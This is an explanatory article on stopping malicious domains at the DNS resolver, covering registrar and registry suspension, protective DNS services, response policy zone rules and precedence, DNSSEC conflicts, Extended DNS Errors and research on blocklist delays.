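# Blocking malicious domains at the DNS resolver: protective DNS and response policy zones

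## Where a domain name can be stopped

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates readable names such as www.google.com into the numeric IP addresses that computers use to reach one another. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Concepts and Facilities*, one of the system's founding documents, reasoned that a database so large and so often updated had to be distributed, with local caching for speed. Many organisations therefore each run part of the DNS. A single lookup can pass through servers run by several of them, and more than one of these organisations can stop a name from working.

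Protective DNS works at the recursive resolver, the server that looks up a name on a client's behalf and returns the answer. The resolver withholds or changes the answer for names on a list of malicious domains, such as those that host phishing pages, distribute malware or send instructions to infected machines. This matters most when the domain's registrar won't disable it.

### One lookup, from device to answer

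Suppose a phisher registers parcel-refund.example and texts people a link to it. (The .example domain is reserved for illustrations, but here it stands for an ordinary top-level domain like .com.) The phisher bought the name through a registrar, a company that acts as a go-between for customers and registries. The registry, which operates .example, then added an entry for the name to its zone, the set of records it publishes. That entry lists the authoritative servers that hold the official records of parcel-refund.example, but doesn't contain the address of the phishing page. The phisher may run those servers or have the registrar or a hired DNS operator run them.

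Now somebody taps the link.

1. The phone has only a stub resolver, a small program that cannot do the whole lookup. It sends the question to a recursive resolver, often one that the internet provider or the employer runs.
2. The recursive resolver checks its cache. If it holds a recent answer, it returns that and the lookup ends here.
3. If not, it asks a root server, whose address it has from its configuration. The root server replies with a referral: no answer, only a list of the servers for .example.
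4. The resolver asks one of the registry's servers and gets a second referral, this time to the authoritative servers for parcel-refund.example.
5. It asks one of those and finally receives an address, say 192.0.2.44, with a time to live (TTL) of 3,600 seconds.
6. It returns the address to the phone and keeps a copy. The phone connects to 192.0.2.44, and the DNS has no further part in what happens.

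Most lookups are shorter than this, because a busy resolver already has the referral for .example in its cache and often the final answer too. The TTL sets the maximum time a resolver may keep a record before it must query again. According to the glossary of DNS terms from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, operators sometimes shorten this time, and some servers go against the standard's advice by ignoring very short TTLs. Resolvers can also cache the fact that a name does not exist.

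Caching delays the effect of stopping a name at its source. If a resolver caches the address of parcel-refund.example for an hour and the registry removes the name ten minutes later, the resolver can keep returning the address for another fifty minutes. It may continue for longer if it has also cached the referral, because it can then query the phisher's authoritative server again without consulting the registry.

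### Who can break the chain

The registrar can suspend the domain by setting a status called clientHold, which removes the domain's entry from the registry's zone. The registry's servers then reply that the name does not exist, so no resolver reaches the phisher's authoritative server. The domain stops resolving for everyone, as Aaron (2026) says in *SAC127*, a presentation from the security committee that advises ICANN, the body that accredits registrars.

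A registry can do the same thing without the registrar. In June 2026 a court in Travis County, Texas, ordered Verisign, the registry for .com, to lock motherless.com, a pornography site whose Luxembourg operator had not introduced the age checks that Texas law requires. The order went only to Verisign, not to the Czech registrar, according to Domain Brief's *Ein Gericht in Texas hat eine .com-Domain weltweit abschalten lassen*. The name left the .com zone and stopped working worldwide. Engineers on a network operators' mailing list discussed moving to registrars outside the United States, but Conrad (2026), in *New DNS vulnerability*, pointed out that this would not have helped, because what counts is the country of the company that runs the top-level domain.

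In that case, the state sued in April 2024, more than two years before the domain stopped resolving. Registries can also suspend domains without a court order, including those used for phishing, but only the registry can make that decision and carry it out.

Whoever operates the domain's authoritative servers can delete its records or stop answering queries for it. This too works for everyone once caches expire, but it's the weakest of the four options. A phisher dropped by one DNS operator can ask the registrar to list another, and if the phisher runs the servers personally, there is no separate operator to take action.

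The operator of a recursive resolver can refuse to return the answer for a domain name, which blocks the name only for that resolver's clients. Blocking at the root servers is impractical because they list only top-level domains, so blocking a phishing page under .example there would also block every other name under .example.

| Where the name stops | Who controls it | For whom it fails | What the phisher still has |
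|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The company that registered the domain | Everyone, as caches expire | The web server, reachable by its address |
| Registry | The operator of the top-level domain | Everyone, as caches expire | The web server, reachable by its address |
| Authoritative server | The domain holder, the registrar or a hired DNS operator | Everyone, as caches expire | The registration, which can point to other servers, and the web server |
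| Recursive resolver | An internet provider, employer or public DNS service | Clients of that resolver | The registration, the authoritative servers and the web server |

### When the registrar will not act

The obvious remedy is for the registrar to suspend the domain, and at many registrars phishing domains don't last long. In *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, researchers sent complaints about 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and 17 hours at most. Domains the researchers had not reported lasted 61 minutes on average, so the complaints seem to have made little difference. The researchers suggest that registrars may already subscribe to feeds of abusive domains, or that other people were complaining at the same time.

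A bulletproof registrar ignores such complaints or delays acting on them. Trustname, an Estonian company, used the word in its advertising. Its website promised action only in "extreme scenarios", which included court orders from all three of the United States, Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Domain Incite's *“Bulletproof” registrar gets third ICANN bollocking* reports ICANN's account of how Trustname handled abuse. After confirming that one customer's domain was spreading malware, Trustname gave the customer three days' notice to move the domain to another registrar. On 11 July 2026 it confirmed that a domain was abusive, and on 14 July it suspended the domain after repeated pressure from ICANN. ICANN said the domain had hosted phishing and harvested payment card details.

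Three days is a long time compared with an average of about an hour. Only the domain's current registrar can set clientHold, so the complainant can't go to another one. If the customer transfers the domain during the notice period, the complainant has to start again with the new registrar.

ICANN can discipline the registrar, but that is slow. Since 2024, its contract with registrars has required them to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and botnets. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated 10 June, accused the registrar Trustname of failing to take "prompt and appropriate mitigation action(s)". After three more notices, ICANN terminated Trustname's accreditation on 27 August, effective 11 September, 93 days after the first notice. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) describes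 this as the first termination on grounds of DNS abuse. When a registrar loses its accreditation, ICANN transfers its domains in bulk to another registrar, and the customers keep them. Someone must then report the malicious domains to the new registrar, which will presumably act on the complaint.

Trustname was small, with fewer than 1,500 domains under generic endings such as .com at one count. It wasn't the only registrar in trouble. Murphy (2026), in *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says*, reports that ICANN sent a breach notice to MainReg, a Bulgarian registrar it accused of being unwilling to investigate abuse reports. According to Mondaq's *L'ICANN Sévit Contre Les Registrars Défaillants* (2026), the share of MainReg's domains reported for phishing was about 48 per cent in November 2025 and still 45 per cent on 5 January.

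### What a resolver can do alone

In the lookup above, the phone acted on a single reply from the recursive resolver and never contacted the root, the registry or the phisher's authoritative server. Whoever runs the resolver can therefore stop the phone from reaching parcel-refund.example by changing or withholding that reply. Aaron lists three ways to do it: the resolver can reply that the name doesn't exist, return a different address (perhaps that of a warning page), or not reply at all.

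None of this needs anyone's consent, because the operator is changing the behaviour of its own machine. APNIC's *Exploring the implementation and security implications of Protective DNS* (2024) names this as the method's advantage over taking a domain down, which needs the cooperation of registrars or law enforcement. The RFC Editor calls a resolver that changes answers this way a "policy-implementing resolver" and notes that a stub resolver generally cannot tell whether it is using one. Cryptographic signatures on DNS records can expose a changed answer if the domain has them and the device checks them. Some people choose a filtering resolver, while others get one from their employer or provider without being told.

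A resolver block also takes effect quickly, starting with the first query after the operator adds the name. Only a device that has already cached the address can keep using it, until the TTL expires.

A block at a resolver only affects lookups that go through that resolver. The phisher keeps the registration, the authoritative servers keep answering, and the phishing page stays online at 192.0.2.44. Anyone who uses another resolver can still open the page, including the same person on the same phone if the office network filters and the mobile network doesn't. The block also doesn't stop malware that has the numeric address in its code, because that malware never queries a resolver. The committee's full report, *SAC127*, says that blocking "merely attempts to prevent access through the most common and convenient pathway". This still helps against phishing, because the text message relies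 on that pathway and the victim isn't trying to get around the block.

For the clients it covers, the block applies to every service that depends on the lookup, including email. A block on parcel-refund.example can also extend to every name beneath it, such as login.parcel-refund.example.

### Changing addresses and changing names

Phishers and malware operators have long used fast flux, in which the authoritative server gives out many different addresses for one name, each with a very short TTL, so that the name points somewhere new every few minutes. This defeats address blocking, because each address is out of date almost as soon as it is listed. It does nothing against a block on the name, because the resolver matches parcel-refund.example and withholds the answer, whatever the address. If anything, the short TTLs help the defender, since clients have to query the resolver more often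 and so meet a new block sooner. But if the phisher moves to parcel-refund2.example, a rule for the old name no longer matches, and someone has to find and list the new one. According to ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026), more than 65 per cent of threat domains are brand-new names.

### Protective DNS and the measures it resembles

Protective DNS is a service that runs filtering resolvers to keep clients away from malicious domains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers one to public bodies. NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)* describes a recursive resolver that prevents access to malicious domains "by simply not resolving them", and adds that the service does no other content filtering. A resolver that blocks gambling sites for a school, or a film-sharing site under a court order, may use the same software, but it isn't providing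 protective DNS because its purpose is different. What counts as malicious is less settled than this definition suggests. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) found that blocklist curators mean different things by "threat", and that one list may block a name that the curators of another deliberately leave open.

Domain suspension happens at the registrar or the registry and removes the name for everybody. Seizure goes further and takes the domain out of the holder's control, often to point it to different content. Like suspension, it can fail if the registrar or registry does not cooperate. TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains* reported that the American registries for .com and .org had complied with a United States court order to hand the domains of a video site, PornXP, to the company Aylo, but that several foreign companies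 apparently had not. The Texas case falls between suspension and seizure because the court attached the domain as property, against a security of 9.14 million dollars, but the effect in the DNS was that of a suspension.

Blocking an IP address happens outside the DNS. A router or firewall drops traffic to 192.0.2.44, even if the device never looked up a name. This stops malware that has the address written into its code, which a resolver cannot do. It also cuts off every other site at that address, and hosting companies often put many sites on one. In a June 2026 session of ICANN's security committee (SSAC, 2026), a speaker discussed a law against pirated football streams that allows an address to be blocked if it serves such streams "predominantly", and complained that the law does not define the word.

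## How a response policy zone changes an answer

To block parcel-refund.example, the operator of a resolver has to specify which queries to treat differently and what to return for them. A response policy zone (RPZ) is an ordinary DNS zone that holds these instructions, though nobody needs to look names up in it. The resolver treats each record as a rule. The name on the left is the trigger, which determines what the rule matches, and the content on the right is the action, which determines what the client gets.

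Paul Vixie and Vernon Schryver designed the format in 2009. Schryver wrote the first implementation, for the DNS server software BIND, and BIND's publisher, the Internet Systems Consortium, published a technical note on the format in 2010. At first a rule could only match a queried name and deny that it existed. Other ways to match and respond were added in steps, which is why some of the notation looks odd. In *DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)*, Vixie and Schryver (2017) say they would probably have chosen a different encoding if they had foreseen all of these additions.

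Anyone may implement the specification for free, and other resolver software, such as Unbound, supports it. But the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) never published it as an RFC, the type of document it uses for internet standards. The document history of the IETF's *DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)* (2017) shows that its DNS working group adopted the draft in March 2017, the draft expired that September, and the group dropped it in July 2021. Vixie and Schryver had issued their own revision in June 2018, apparently the last. That October, Vixie (2018), in *independent reviewers needed for DNS RPZ RFC*, was still looking for reviewers because none of the three he had suggested had time.

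### Triggers and actions

A rule can match any of five things. The examples use an invented DNS host, harbour-dns.example.

| Trigger | What it matches | How the record's name looks |
|---|---|---|
| Client address | The device that sent the query | 32.9.113.0.203.rpz-client-ip |
| Queried name (QNAME) | The name the client asked for | parcel-refund.example |
| Address in the answer | An address the true answer contains | 32.44.2.0.192.rpz-ip |
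| Name of an authoritative server (NSDNAME) | A server that holds records for the domain or a parent domain | ns1.harbour-dns.example.rpz-nsdname |
| Address of an authoritative server (NSIP) | The address of such a server | 24.0.100.51.198.rpz-nsip |

In an address trigger, the address is written backwards after the number of bits that must match. So 32.44.2.0.192 matches only 192.0.2.44, while 24.0.100.51.198 matches the 256 addresses that start with 198.51.100. A trigger on a queried name matches only that name. To cover subdomains such as login.parcel-refund.example as well, the operator adds a wildcard rule, *.parcel-refund.example.

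Most actions are encoded as CNAME records, which normally make one name an alias for another. To represent these actions, Vixie and Schryver chose alias targets that have no use in the real DNS.

| Action | Record | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Name does not exist (NXDOMAIN) | CNAME . | A reply that there is no such name |
| No data (NODATA) | CNAME *. | A reply with no records in it |
| Pass through | CNAME rpz-passthru. | The true answer |
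| Drop | CNAME rpz-drop. | Nothing at all |
| Force TCP | CNAME rpz-tcp-only. | A cut-off reply, so that the client must ask again over TCP |
| Local data | Any ordinary record, such as A 198.51.100.80 | The operator's own answer |

Forcing TCP defends against attackers who send queries under a victim's address so that the resolver floods the victim with replies. A TCP connection starts with an exchange of messages in both directions, which an attacker with a forged address can't complete.

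A rule's local data replaces everything the DNS holds for the name. If the rule contains only an IP address and the client asks for the domain's mail server, the resolver normally returns no data instead of the phisher's record.

### Which rule wins

Several rules can match the same lookup, but only one can change the reply. To choose it, the resolver compares the matching rules on a fixed sequence of criteria and uses the first criterion on which they differ.

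1. If the lookup follows an alias, a match on the original name beats a match on the alias's target.
2. If the rules are in different zones, the zone that comes first in the resolver's configuration wins.
3. Within a zone, an exact name beats a wildcard, and a longer wildcard beats a shorter one.
4. Between different triggers in a zone, the ranking is client address, queried name, address in the answer, name of the authoritative server, address of the authoritative server.
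5. Between address rules of the same type, the narrower range wins.

The specification also includes two tie-breakers, based on the order of server names and of addresses. Vixie and Schryver call them arbitrary, but they are there so that two resolvers with the same zones always make the same choice.

A rule's action does not affect its precedence, so a pass-through rule is ranked like any other. An operator who subscribes to somebody else's zone can therefore list a small zone of exceptions before it, and the exceptions will take effect. If the exceptions are listed after the subscribed zone, they may have no effect, because even a broad rule about a name server in an earlier zone overrides a rule for an exact name in a later one.

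### Six records against a bulletproof host

Suppose the phisher's DNS host, Harbour, ignores complaints. Its customers register their domains through a dozen different registrars, but all of them use its server ns1.harbour-dns.example. An employer gives its resolver this zone, leaving aside the housekeeping records that every zone needs:

```
$ORIGIN rpz.employer.example.
parcel-refund.example                CNAME .
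*.parcel-refund.example              CNAME .
florist.example                      CNAME rpz-passthru.
*.florist.example                    CNAME rpz-passthru.
ns1.harbour-dns.example.rpz-nsdname  CNAME .
32.9.113.0.203.rpz-client-ip         CNAME rpz-passthru.
```

The florist is a legitimate customer of Harbour and supplies the employer. The last record exempts the computer of a security analyst who needs to study the phishing pages.

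| Query | Rules that match | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for parcel-refund.example | Exact name, name server | No such name |
| An employee asks for login.parcel-refund.example | Wildcard, name server | No such name |
| An employee asks for parcel-refund2.example, registered an hour ago | Name server | No such name |
| An employee asks for www.florist.example | Florist wildcard, name server | The true answer |
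| The analyst asks for parcel-refund.example | Client address, exact name, name server | The true answer |

A list of blocked names would have missed the new domain, parcel-refund2.example. But to look it up, the resolver needs the registry's referral, which contains ns1.harbour-dns.example, so a rule against that name server matches. The rule works even if nobody has discovered the domain, and regardless of which registrar sold it. Vixie and Schryver say that such rules can be more effective because criminals change their domains and addresses more easily than their name servers. If Harbour renames its server, a rule on the server's address still matches.

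Some criminals publish a false list of name servers on their own authoritative server. A common false list contains only a dot. The registry's referral has to list the real name servers, or nobody could reach the domain, so Vixie and Schryver consider it the better evidence when checking both is impractical. Resolvers that use whichever list is in the cache can block a domain at one moment and allow it the next.

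The name server rule does a lot of damage if legitimate customers share the server. Suppose Harbour serves 2,000 domains and 300 of them belong to clubs, shops and charities. The employer's staff lose access to all 300, including email to them, and the employer learns of each one only when somebody complains. The florist avoided this because somebody knew about it. A company that uses Harbour only for a backup name server is also blocked, since one matching server is enough. The rule also blocks shop.bakery.example if it's an alias for a name at Harbour, even though the bakery's own domain is elsewhere.

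The check also covers the servers of every parent domain, so a rule that named one of the .com registry's servers could block all of .com. Some resolvers have a setting that stops the check before it reaches that level. A name server rule makes sense for a host whose customers are nearly all criminals, but a rule against a large commercial DNS operator would block its many legitimate customers too. *Considerations for Protective DNS Server Operators* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide for those who run such services, says that protective DNS mainly uses triggers on the queried name.

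### How rules reach the resolver

An employer can write six records by hand, but most zones come from companies whose business is collecting malicious names. Vixie and Schryver mention a 2016 zone that held almost 8 million rules in 200 megabytes. The quality of these lists, the subject of the next section, limits how well response policy zones can work.

Because an RPZ is a DNS zone, the provider can distribute it by zone transfer, the method DNS servers have long used to copy zones from one another.

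1. The provider adds or removes a rule and raises the zone's serial number.
2. It notifies the subscribers' resolvers.
3. Each resolver requests the changes since the serial number it already holds. A new subscriber requests the whole zone.
4. The resolver updates its copy and applies the new rules to the queries that follow.

If the provider lists a domain by mistake, it sends the correction by zone transfer too. The resolver caches the true records rather than the changed ones, so it can return the right address once the mistaken rule is gone. The provider and the resolver can authenticate transfers with a shared key to stop anyone else from inserting a false rule. This doesn't encrypt the transfers, so an eavesdropper can still read the list.

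The subscriber can override the provider's actions. One setting replaces them all with a single action, such as sending every blocked client to the subscriber's own warning page. Another turns the zone off but logs what it would have blocked, so an administrator can test a new list before relying on it.

### Sinkholes and warning pages

With local data, the resolver can redirect the client to another destination, such as a sinkhole, a server that receives connections meant for the criminals. When malware on a laptop looks up the command-and-control domain that gives it instructions, the resolver returns the sinkhole's address. The malware connects, and the sinkhole's log shows which laptop needs cleaning. If the rule's target is a wildcard, such as *.sinkhole.employer.example, the resolver replaces the asterisk with the queried name. The sinkhole's DNS server can then log which domain the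 malware looked up.

People are usually redirected to a page that explains the block. This works over plain HTTP, but most websites now use HTTPS, where the browser requires a certificate proving that the server is parcel-refund.example. The employer's server can't provide one, so the person sees a certificate error instead of the explanation.

An employer can get around this by installing its own root certificate on every device, so that the devices accept certificates its equipment produces. Wing, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS*, point out that this isn't practical for homes, schools, small offices or employees' own phones. They also worry that some people learn to click through certificate errors, and that others switch to a resolver that doesn't filter and lose their protection. Even where the block page works, the operator of its server can see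 who tried to visit what.

### The conflict with signed answers

DNSSEC adds cryptographic signatures to DNS records, which can expose a changed answer. The operator of a filtering resolver can't produce valid signatures for the answers it changes because it doesn't have the phisher's signing key.

By default, a resolver with an RPZ does not change the answer if the domain is signed and the client has asked for the signatures. This leaves a gap, because phishers can sign their domains too. Many operators close it with a setting called break-dnssec, which makes the resolver change the answer anyway and omit the signatures. A client that checks signatures then rejects the reply as a forgery.

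The phone is still mostly protected, because it doesn't get the address of the phishing page. But it also discards the address of the warning page, so the redirection fails. The client may also query another resolver, which may not filter. *Extended DNS Errors*, by Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, cites an estimate that about 11 per cent of clients that get a server failure because of bad signatures try the next resolver on their list.

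Many devices rely on their resolver to check DNSSEC signatures, so they accept a forged "no such name" answer. This makes filtering easier, but, as Wing and colleagues observe, it also undermines the guarantee that DNSSEC was supposed to give.

### Telling the client about the block

A bare "no such name" looks the same whether the domain has expired or a resolver has blocked it. Extended DNS Errors, which Kumari and colleagues specify in an IETF standard, let the resolver attach a numbered reason and a short text. Five of the codes matter here:

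- 4, Forged Answer: the resolver has returned a substitute answer, perhaps the address of a warning page.
- 15, Blocked: the operator's own security policy forbids the name.
- 16, Censored: an outside party, such as a court, required the block. (The French orders against the resolver Quad9 come up later.)
- 17, Filtered: the client asked for this kind of filtering.
- 18, Prohibited: the client isn't allowed to use this server.

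An attacker on an unencrypted connection can forge these codes as easily as the rest of the reply. Software may therefore log or display them but must not let them change how it handles the answer. The codes also don't show who blocked the domain or where to complain. Wing and colleagues propose adding machine-readable fields for a contact address, the blocking organisation's name, a justification and a more specific code, such as one for malware. A client would have to request this information and could act on it only if the connection protected the reply from tampering.

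By August 2026 the IETF had approved the proposal and sent it to the RFC Editor for publication. A first version had failed the final round of comments, and people were still arguing about the use of a readable explanation that browsers may not display (IETF, 2026). That concern seems fair, because this information can replace the warning page only if browsers show it.

### What protective resolvers actually return

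Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined 42 popular DNS providers and found that 28 offered protective DNS (*Understanding the Implementation and Security Implications of Protective DNS Services*, NDSS security conference, 2024). They queried those 28 providers for known malicious names to see what answers they returned. Sixteen of the 28 disclosed nothing about the source of their blocklists, and only two gave users an explicit way to report a mistake.

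The researchers then tested open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. In early 2022 they found 193,888 that stayed reachable for two months. They used machines in the United States, Japan and Britain to query each one for 10,000 malicious names and 100 popular ones. To detect changed answers, they compared the replies with those of the authoritative servers and with a historical database of DNS answers. They counted a resolver as protective if it changed the answers for more than 50 of the malicious names, the threshold that best separated the known protective resolvers from the others.

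Liu and colleagues found 17,601 protective resolvers in 117 countries, 9.08 per cent of those they tested. The share was 21.6 per cent in the United States, 4.53 per cent in China and 1.05 per cent in Russia. They consider the total a lower bound, partly because they didn't test resolvers that serve only one provider's customers. The total may also include some state censorship, which is hard to distinguish from protective DNS from the outside. The largest group with shared settings was 379 resolvers in Oman, where the state filters the DNS extensively.

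| What the resolver returned | Providers (of 28) | Open protective resolvers (of 17,601) |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a safe server | 14 | 9,935 (56.5%) |
| A reserved address, such as 127.0.0.1 | 4 | 7,209 (41.0%) |
| No data | 6 | 822 (4.7%) |
| An alias for a safe name | 4 | 449 (2.6%) |
| An error code | 2 | 408 (2.3%) |

Some resolvers used several methods, so the columns add up to more than the total. Vixie and Schryver call "no such name" the most common RPZ action, yet hardly any of these resolvers returned an error code. Many of them may not use RPZ, or their operators may override its actions, and the replies alone aren't enough to tell which.

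Few people would have learned why a page failed to load, because only 162 of the 577 safe addresses displayed a notice of the block. Fourteen offered a way to complain. The resolvers blocked an average of 962 of the 4,231 malware domains in the test, although some of those domains were already dead.

Filtering added little delay. For six of the eight providers that ran both filtered and unfiltered resolvers, the two had median response times within 2 milliseconds of each other. When there was nothing in the cache, blocked names got faster replies: 70 per cent were answered within 0.2 seconds, compared with 44 per cent of other names. This is likely because the resolver checks its list first and skips the lookup, an explanation that experts at DNS companies confirmed. Skipping the lookup has a drawback that Vixie and Schryver had already described. A phisher can query the resolver for a domain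 and watch the domain's authoritative server. If no query arrives, the domain is probably on the list.

The study also found outright flaws:

- Twenty-eight resolvers punished the client as well as the name. After queries for malicious domains, they stopped answering that client altogether, even for google.com, and in one case for up to 12 hours. An attacker could send such queries under a victim's address and cut the victim off. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested this mainly against their own machines.
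- Twenty-six resolvers sent blocked clients to places that nobody controlled any more. Twenty-one used abandoned cloud addresses and five used a domain that was free to register. Whoever takes over such an address or domain receives the victims.
- A further 105 returned the safe address and the malicious one together, and left the client to pick.
- Thirteen providers changed only some types of record. Seven returned the original text (TXT) records, in which malware can receive instructions.

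An RPZ that follows the specification avoids the last of these flaws, because its "no such name" and "no data" actions apply to every record type, and local data normally hides the types it doesn't include. The other flaws come from how operators run their services, so a rule format can't prevent them.

### Advice to operators in 2026

Much of the same team wrote the draft guide for operators, and its security advice follows from these findings. Duan and colleagues recommend that operators never return the original record with the changed one, and that they cover all record types, IPv6 and encrypted DNS. They also advise operators to check regularly that they still control every address and domain they redirect people to. They warn against cutting off a client that sends many malicious queries. An oversized reply is better because it forces the client to use TCP, which exposes a forged address.

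The advice on which address to return has changed. In 2024 the researchers considered reserved addresses the safest reply. The newer guide warns that 192.168.0.1 may be somebody's home router, and that 127.0.0.1 makes the client connect to itself, possibly to a vulnerable program. It also asks operators to explain blocks on a web page or through Extended DNS Errors, and to give people a way to appeal. Its example of such an error uses code 18, but code 15 or 17 would fit better because the standard reserves 18 for clients that may not use the server.

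The guide has no official standing. It was presented to the IETF's DNS working group in March 2026, but a participant who signed as Ondrej expressed a feeling on the group's mailing list that the group should not adopt it, and suggested that those interested could form a new group. The draft by Duan and colleagues expired in July.

They recommend that operators list full names and avoid both keywords and wildcards, because a cloud company may host thousands of unrelated customers under one domain. The advice against wildcards is their most debatable recommendation. It is clearly right for shared domains, but the phisher owns everything under parcel-refund.example. If the operator lists only login.parcel-refund.example, the phisher can create login2.parcel-refund.example in a few seconds without paying a registrar.

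## How domains get onto blocklists, and what the lists miss

A resolver can block parcel-refund.example only after someone has found the domain and judged it malicious. Threat-intelligence companies do much of this work and supply lists of malicious domains to the operators of filtering resolvers. The search takes time, and phishing campaigns often end within a day, so a campaign can be over before its domain is listed.

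### From registration to the first refusal

Before a supplier can list a newly registered phishing domain, it has to learn that the domain exists. Registries for endings such as .com and .shop share copies of their zones with approved users, but only once a day. Certificate logs, where issuing authorities publicly record new HTTPS certificates, can be faster.

Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024), in *DarkDNS*, searched these logs for new domains between November 2023 and January 2024 and found 6.8 million, half of them within 45 minutes of registration. But many new domains don't get a certificate straight away, so the logs revealed only 42 per cent of new domains before the daily copies did. About 1 per cent of the 6.8 million never appeared in a daily copy because they were registered and removed between two copies. Over half of these short-lived domains lasted less than six hours, and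 two large registrars told the researchers that such domains are most likely malicious. The logs also missed many short-lived domains. The Dutch registry knew of 334 under .nl, but the researchers had found only 99.

The supplier then has to work out what parcel-refund.example is for. Visiting the page isn't always enough, because phishing sites commonly show harmless content or an error message to visitors that look like security crawlers (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, *Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020). Reports from banks, internet providers and the public help, but they come later. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), Lim, Mok and colleagues studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. Domains that attackers had registered themselves reached a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration. The delay varied by brand, with a median of 1.4 days for domains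 imitating the United States Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. DNSFilter, which sells DNS filtering, found an average of just over 10 days between a domain's registration and its appearance in a feed.

These delays include any time a domain sat unused after the phisher bought it, when it put no one at risk. The 16.3-day figure therefore probably overstates how long victims were exposed.

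Before adding a domain to the list, the supplier should check that it belongs there, and one safeguard is to wait until several sources agree. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, counted a domain as malicious only if at least five scanning engines had flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. Such a threshold removes mistakes but means waiting for the slower engines. The resolver's operator may check again. One operator wrote on a mailing list of DNS-OARC (2024), an association for people who run DNS servers, that its analysts consider how many different clients request a blocked domain, how old the domain is and how well its source has performed lately. Customers report other mistakes by phone or email.

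Once the supplier publishes the rule, a zone transfer carries it to the subscribers' resolvers. Resolvers that use other lists may start blocking the domain later. Lim and colleagues took the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports of phishing, and checked when six other lists named the same domains. Four of them were a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days behind, and one, Phishunt, was 931 days behind. The 931-day lag looks like an artefact of data collection, which began in 2021 for APWG's list but only in May 2024 for the others. A domain that Phishunt listed in 2022 could therefore look years late. The same problem may inflate the shorter lags.

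Finally, a device that cached a domain's address before the block can keep using it until the cached answer expires. Lim and colleagues found a median TTL of 3,994 seconds, just over an hour. This delay hardly matters, because anyone whose device has cached the address has probably already seen the page.

| Stage | Measured delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting in certificate logs | Half within 45 minutes of registration, among domains found this way | Sommese and colleagues |
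| First appearance on a phishing blocklist | Median of 16.3 days after registration | Lim and colleagues |
| Appearance on four other lists | Median of 2.3 to 4.4 days after APWG's list | Lim and colleagues |
| Expiry of cached answers | Median of about 67 minutes | Lim and colleagues |

### The phisher's head start

Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company to study the effect of delays in detecting and blocking phishing pages. Many pages that imitated the company loaded images from its servers, so it could see when people visited them. Between October 2018 and September 2019, they recorded 4.8 million victims. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit to a page and the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected the page nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. About 62 per cent of the visits happened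 before detection.

These figures are old and concern one brand, but newer ones aren't much more encouraging. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, revisited 286,237 phishing links from APWG's list every half hour. Half of the sites were offline within 5.46 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, included only 18.4 per cent of the links and took 4.5 days on average to add those. According to the researchers, 84 per cent of the phishing sites were down before Google detected them. Google's list works in the browser, not the resolver, but suppliers of DNS blocklists also need to list phishing sites while they are still online.

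Blocklists almost always miss the shortest-lived domains or add them too late. Sommese and colleagues looked for 42,358 confirmed short-lived domains on ten blocklists. Only 2,123 appeared on at least one list, and 94 per cent of those were listed after the domain had been deleted. A rule blocking a deleted domain is useful only if somebody registers the name again.

A late block can still prevent a lot of harm from the pages that survive. The sites that Lee and colleagues followed lasted 54 hours on average, ten times the median, because some stayed up for weeks. In the older study, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of victims, and some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months.

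It is unclear how many phishing domains survive that long. Lim and colleagues found that domains disappeared from the registry's zone an average of 11.5 days after detection, whereas *INFERMAL* reports that phishing attacks typically end within a day of blocklisting. Both can be true, because a few long-lived domains can raise the average.

### Blocking names because they are new

A resolver can avoid the wait by refusing to resolve any new domain. *Newly Registered Domains*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises companies to block such domains or watch them closely.

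An operator can judge how new a domain is by its registration date, which it has to get from registry data, or by whether anyone has looked the domain up recently. Akamai, which receives anonymised queries from internet providers, calls a domain "newly observed" if its data contains no other query for it in the previous 60 days. Other organisations use windows of between 30 minutes and 72 hours. The query method flags parcel-refund.example when the first victim looks it up, so nobody has to find the domain in advance. But it also flags mistyped names and old websites with few visitors.

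Most new domains are harmless. Infoblox (2025), another DNS security company, classified 25.1 per cent of 100.8 million newly observed domains as malicious or suspicious. A resolver that blocked all of the new domains would have refused about 75 million that Infoblox had not flagged. In early April 2025, DNSFilter (2025) still considered 19 per cent of the new domains from the first quarter potentially malicious. Both companies sell protection against new domains, so they have little reason to understate the danger. Sommese and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks figure of 70 per cent of newly registered domains, but that includes names that were merely suspicious or "not safe for work".

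Whether it is acceptable to block legitimate new domains depends on who uses the resolver. An employer can block new domains for a few days and unblock a supplier's new website when somebody asks. On a public resolver, the same rule would block the websites of newly opened shops, and their owners might never find out why customers couldn't reach them. Phishers can also evade the rule by registering a domain and waiting until it no longer counts as new. DNSFilter addresses one variation of this by also treating recently transferred domains as new.

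Prediction is a more selective alternative. *MANTIS* (2025) presents a system that watches hosting infrastructure with a bad reputation and judges the domains that appear there without looking at their pages. Its developers report that it finds 19,000 new malicious domains a day, days to weeks before popular blocklists do. They put its precision, the share of flagged domains that are malicious, at 99.7 per cent. At that rate, about 57 of the domains flagged each day would be innocent, or some 20,000 a year.

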